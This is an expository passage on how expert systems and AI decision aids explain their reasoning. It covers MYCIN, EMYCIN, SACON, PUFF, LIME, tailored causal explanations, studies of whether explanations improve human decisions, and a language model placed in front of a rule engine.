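Fennel and Johannes want developers to consider explanation at every stage of a project. They repeat a suggestion that early interviews with experts yield better material for explanations than for solving problems. They also recommend "if, then, because" rules instead of "if, then" rules. MYCIN's tetracycline rule would then read "If the patient is under 8, then don't prescribe tetracycline, because it discolours developing teeth."

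Writing down that last clause takes a minute while the expert is present. But if the clause is only English text, someone can change the rule and forget to update the reason, which is the weakness Swartout found in canned text.

Developers of learned models face a similar choice before training. The retinal system could show doctors a tissue map only because its first network was trained on scans in which people had marked the tissues.

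The main objection to planning explanations in advance is that researchers may be able to recover a system's reasons later. Nobody designed Claude to show how it gets from Dallas to Austin, but researchers traced the steps anyway. If they could do this easily and accurately for any answer, developers could postpone most decisions about explanation. So far the method works well for only a minority of prompts. The case for planning ahead therefore depends on how difficult and unreliable tracing is, and better tools would weaken it.

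### EMYCIN in structural engineering

MYCIN's explainer is good evidence that the same explanation architecture can work in different subjects. The Stanford group removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and kept the rule interpreter, the explanation routines and the tools for adding rules. They called the result EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN". Van Melle (1979) reports in *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* that developers used it to build advisory systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

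SACON, the engineering system, helped engineers use MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as bridges and aircraft wings behave under load. MARC had so many options that learning them all took about a year. SACON asked about the structure, estimated the worst stresses and recommended a type of analysis. In one demonstration it asked 26 questions about the wing of a Boeing 747.

Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that the explanation and question-answering routines needed no significant reprogramming. They found only a few places where MYCIN's medical origins had influenced the design too much, notably in the wording of prompts and advice. SACON didn't use certainty factors because its cautious estimates of stress let it draw definite conclusions.

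The explainer transferred so easily because the situation had hardly changed. A person still answered questions at a terminal, and the program still worked backwards through an expert's rules. EMYCIN could translate a rule about metal into English as easily as a rule about bacteria.

SACON also carried over MYCIN's main gap, the lack of reasons behind its rules. One SACON rule concludes that fatigue is a problem if a part is metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30 percent, the relative stress is above 0.9, and the load repeats between 1,000 and 10,000 times. An engineer who asked why SACON needed the number of repetitions could read this rule but wouldn't learn how repeated loading weakens metal. The gap may have mattered more in SACON than in MYCIN, since SACON was meant for people without expertise in the analysis.

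Bennett and Engelmore add that explanations would be better if the program also stored its overall pattern of inference. In SACON, that pattern runs from loads to stresses, then to the behaviour of the structure, and finally to a choice of analysis. EMYCIN couldn't supply this because the pattern is specific to structural engineering. As evidence of success, Bennett and Engelmore report that formulating the knowledge took about two months of the expert's time, and that programming and testing the rules took about as long again. They don't report whether engineers found the explanations useful.

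### PUFF drops the conversation

PUFF interpreted lung tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Its developers first built it in EMYCIN, with 64 rules. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983), in *PUFF*, report that this version sometimes asked questions in an unusual order and needed better explanations of both its questions and its final interpretation. Physicians often explain a diagnosis by comparing the patient with a typical case. PUFF had only small, separate rules, so it couldn't recognize when a patient fitted or departed from a typical pattern.

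The question-and-answer format was also a poor fit for the laboratory. The test results were already in a computer, so a physician had no reason to sit at a terminal and answer questions. An explanation feature built around "Why are you asking?" is of little use in a program that doesn't ask the user questions.

The developers therefore translated the rules into ordinary procedures in the programming language BASIC. The new version, which grew to 400 rules, ran without a dialogue with the user and printed a report for a physician to check, edit and sign.

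The explanation was now part of the report. Some of PUFF's rules had two conclusions, one for the program to reason with and one for the physician to read. Rule 011, for example, concluded with a certainty of 0.5 that an airway obstruction was moderate, and added the sentence "Reduced mid-expiratory flow indicates moderate airway obstruction" to the findings.

After PUFF went into routine use in 1979, it interpreted more than 4,000 cases. Physicians accepted about 85 percent of its reports unchanged. Most of their edits added a comparison with an earlier visit, which the system was not designed to make.

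Aikins and colleagues also tested PUFF on 144 new cases. They counted two diagnoses as agreeing if their severity differed by no more than one degree, but never counted a normal result as agreeing with mild disease. PUFF's diagnoses agreed with those of the physician who had supplied its rules in 96 percent of comparisons and with those of an outside physician in 89 percent. The two physicians agreed with each other in 92 percent.

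Aikins and colleagues think physicians accepted PUFF partly because its explanations were detailed enough to help them recognise and correct a wrong diagnosis. This is plausible, but the test measured agreement about diagnoses, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to acceptance. Physicians may also have accepted PUFF because it saved them time and fitted into the laboratory's routine.

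MYCIN's explainer thus worked with little change in structural engineering but fitted poorly in another branch of medicine. In these two cases, the timing and the user's task mattered more than the subject. The hospital's specialised BASIC program also became incompatible with the EMYCIN version, and developers sometimes struggled to carry changes from one to the other.

### Methods that accept any model

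LIME and SHAP look even more general than EMYCIN. They don't require rules. They only have to change the input and observe the output, so the same basic procedure can explain a loan refusal, the reading of an X-ray or the classification of an email.

When an explanation method works by changing a model's input, someone has to decide what to change for each application. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, removes words from text and patches of similar pixels from images. For a loan decision, the lender must also choose a comparison group for Shapley values and specify which facts a counterfactual may alter.

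Lenders can make these choices about explanation after training the model. But an explanation method added after training can't give meaning to inputs that have none on their own, such as the individual pixels of an X-ray.

### A portable explainer with local additions

The Explainable Expert Systems project tried to combine general and domain-specific parts. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, argue that an explainer supplied with a general tool for building expert systems can contain only strategies that work in any domain, and that developers should be able to add strategies for their own users.

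A strategy in their system is a small plan with conditions. One strategy explains a concept by analogy, and it applies only if the system can find a similar concept that the user already understands or that has come up in the conversation. The plan is the same in any domain, but the concepts come from each system's knowledge base.

Besides the Lisp adviser and the prototypes for computer networks and cardiac care, the project used its framework for a system that diagnosed faults in a space station. Moore and Paris report that they could reuse a considerable number of strategies across these domains: those for justifying actions, defining terms, and describing objects and how the system solved problems in general. Moore and Paris still expected some domains to need their own strategies.

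This is a more ambitious kind of transfer than EMYCIN's, because these systems could also justify their advice. But their strategies for justifying an action worked only if someone had supplied the justification, so for each new domain developers had to provide definitions, facts and problem-solving methods in a form the explainer could use. The reusable part was the knowledge of how to hold an explanatory conversation. Moore and Paris call their experience promising, but they don't report how many strategies there were or any results from users.

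### Fitting a causal chain to the reader

Users within one domain can differ as much as users in different domains. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a prototype that adjusts one medical explanation to the reader's expertise. In their main example, overactive parathyroid glands make bone break down faster, which raises the level of calcium in the blood and then in the urine, where it can form kidney stones.

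The developer scores each concept in the chain for complexity and importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program includes a concept in its explanation if the concept's complexity lies between the user's expertise and two points above it, or if its importance is at least two points above the user's expertise. It always includes both ends of the chain. When the user asks for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rises by another two points.

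| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Included | Included | Included |
| Raised cyclic AMP, a chemical signal in cells | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| More active osteoclasts, cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | – | – | Included |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | Included | Included |
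| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Included | Included | Included |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | Included | Included |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Included | Included | Included |

The program's explanation for a beginner is that overactive glands raise blood calcium, which causes stones. The explanation for a more expert reader also includes the osteoclasts. High blood calcium is too simple for a reader at level 6, but the program keeps it because the concept has an importance of 8.

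The program can use the same causal network to reason and to explain, so it can shorten an explanation by leaving out steps, without adding any it didn't use. This makes it safer than a separate explainer such as REX.

Wallis and Shortliffe's program also adjusts its explanation to the type of rule. When red blood cells break down in a fetus, a substance called bilirubin almost certainly builds up in the amniotic fluid. The backward rule, which infers the breakdown from the bilirubin, is less certain because the mother's blood can also get into the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. When the user asks about this rule, the program explains how the breakdown leads to the bilirubin and then lists the other possible causes. MYCIN, by contrast, just quoted its backward rules about steroids.

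The selection procedure could work in any field with causal chains, but each field needs its own scores. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that biochemical detail is unimportant for understanding most hormone disorders but essential for glycogen storage diseases, which affect how the body stores sugar. A specialist therefore has to score each concept in its context.

One number is also a crude description of what a person knows, since a doctor might know a great deal about hormones and little about kidneys. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest separate ratings for different areas, which the program would update as the user asks questions. Gilbert doubts that programs can do this well, because ordinary use gives them too little evidence to sort people into more than a few broad groups. Asking users to rate themselves avoids the guesswork, if they judge their own knowledge correctly.

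### Better decisions or more reliance

Designing explanations for each domain is worthwhile only if they help people perform better. In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) found that people who received AI advice with explanations performed better on average than people without any support, but that the explanations added little compared with AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

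Haag also found that the type of explanation, taken alone, made no significant difference. This seriously challenges domain-specific design, since tailoring should help only if some explanations suit a task better than others. A type could still help with one task and hurt with another, with the two effects canceling out in an average, but evidence for this would have to come from experiments that vary both the explanation and the task.

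Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on a broader question, whether people and AI together do better than whichever of the two is better alone. On average, the combination did worse, with an effect size of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, so if scores typically vary by 10 points, −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, and most of the systems in the table are used for such tasks.

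These figures describe teamwork in general and don't isolate the effect of explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should also test how people learn while working with AI. A doctor who uses a system for months may discover where it fails, which a volunteer in a short experiment has little chance to do.

An explanation can even make mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model could predict its output better, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also less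 able to correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* (2025) notes that most studies of tasks such as predicting loan repayment have tested feature-based explanations, and that the evidence on whether these improve accuracy is inconclusive. An explanation that improves a loan officer's accuracy also may not help a refused applicant understand and contest the refusal letter.

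In medicine, 23 of the 34 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured clinical decisions reported better performance, and four found no significant change. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent with example-based explanations. But most of the 34 studies compared clinicians before and after they received help, or measured how often they agreed with the AI. These comparisons don't separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's, which may be why the results look better than Haag's.

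*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of existing studies, found that experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less than junior ones, who stood to gain more from it. This difference is reasonable for the groups as a whole, but individual clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in unreliable ones, but occasionally they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

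Clinicians in the same job can also react differently to the same model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten sonographers estimate fetal age from ultrasound images using a model that compares each image with prototypes. The sonographers varied in how much they trusted and relied on the model and in how well they performed, so an explanation that suits the average user may not suit a particular one.

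*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies and links excessive reliance on AI to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring. It also describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. An explanation that helps a specialist who has ten minutes to decide may only reassure an emergency doctor who has one minute. Before settling on an explanation, designers can run the same kind of test with the errors and time limits of the intended workplace.

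### A language model in front of a rule engine

Builders can also have a language model handle the conversation while a rule engine makes the decision and keeps a trace. This could remove one of MYCIN's greatest inconveniences, its crude matching of English questions, and would let a doctor volunteer facts in any order.

Suppose a doctor types in January, "She turns eight in March. Can I give her tetracycline?" The language model converts the message into two facts: the patient's age is 7, and the proposed drug is tetracycline. The rule engine applies the rule for children under 8, concludes that the doctor should avoid the drug, and records the facts and the rule. The language model then turns this record into a reply.

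The trace accurately records what the engine did, but the language model can introduce errors before or after the engine runs. If it mistakenly enters the patient's age as 8, the trace will accurately record a decision based on the wrong age. When it writes the reply, it might give the doctor a correct decision with a false explanation, such as that tetracycline is too weak for children, which appears nowhere in the rules.

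Designers can reduce both risks. The program can show the doctor the two facts before the engine uses them, much as MYCIN let doctors look up and change their earlier answers. It can also print the original rule beside the reply and give only medical reasons that come from a stored "because" clause.

A test of such a system should measure the translation, the decision and the reply separately. Suppose the rules are always right, and the language model translates 95 percent of the questions correctly and reports 95 percent of the traces accurately. If the errors are independent, both steps succeed in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of conversations. A test that checked only the decisions would miss the inaccurate reports.

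The design also depends on having rules worth tracing. It could suit advice on social security benefits, where legislators and officials have already written down the conditions for a payment. For a chest X-ray, the system would first need a reliable way to turn the image into facts such as "a mass with an irregular border". A neural network would probably have to do that, so the rule engine's trace would start from the network's output.
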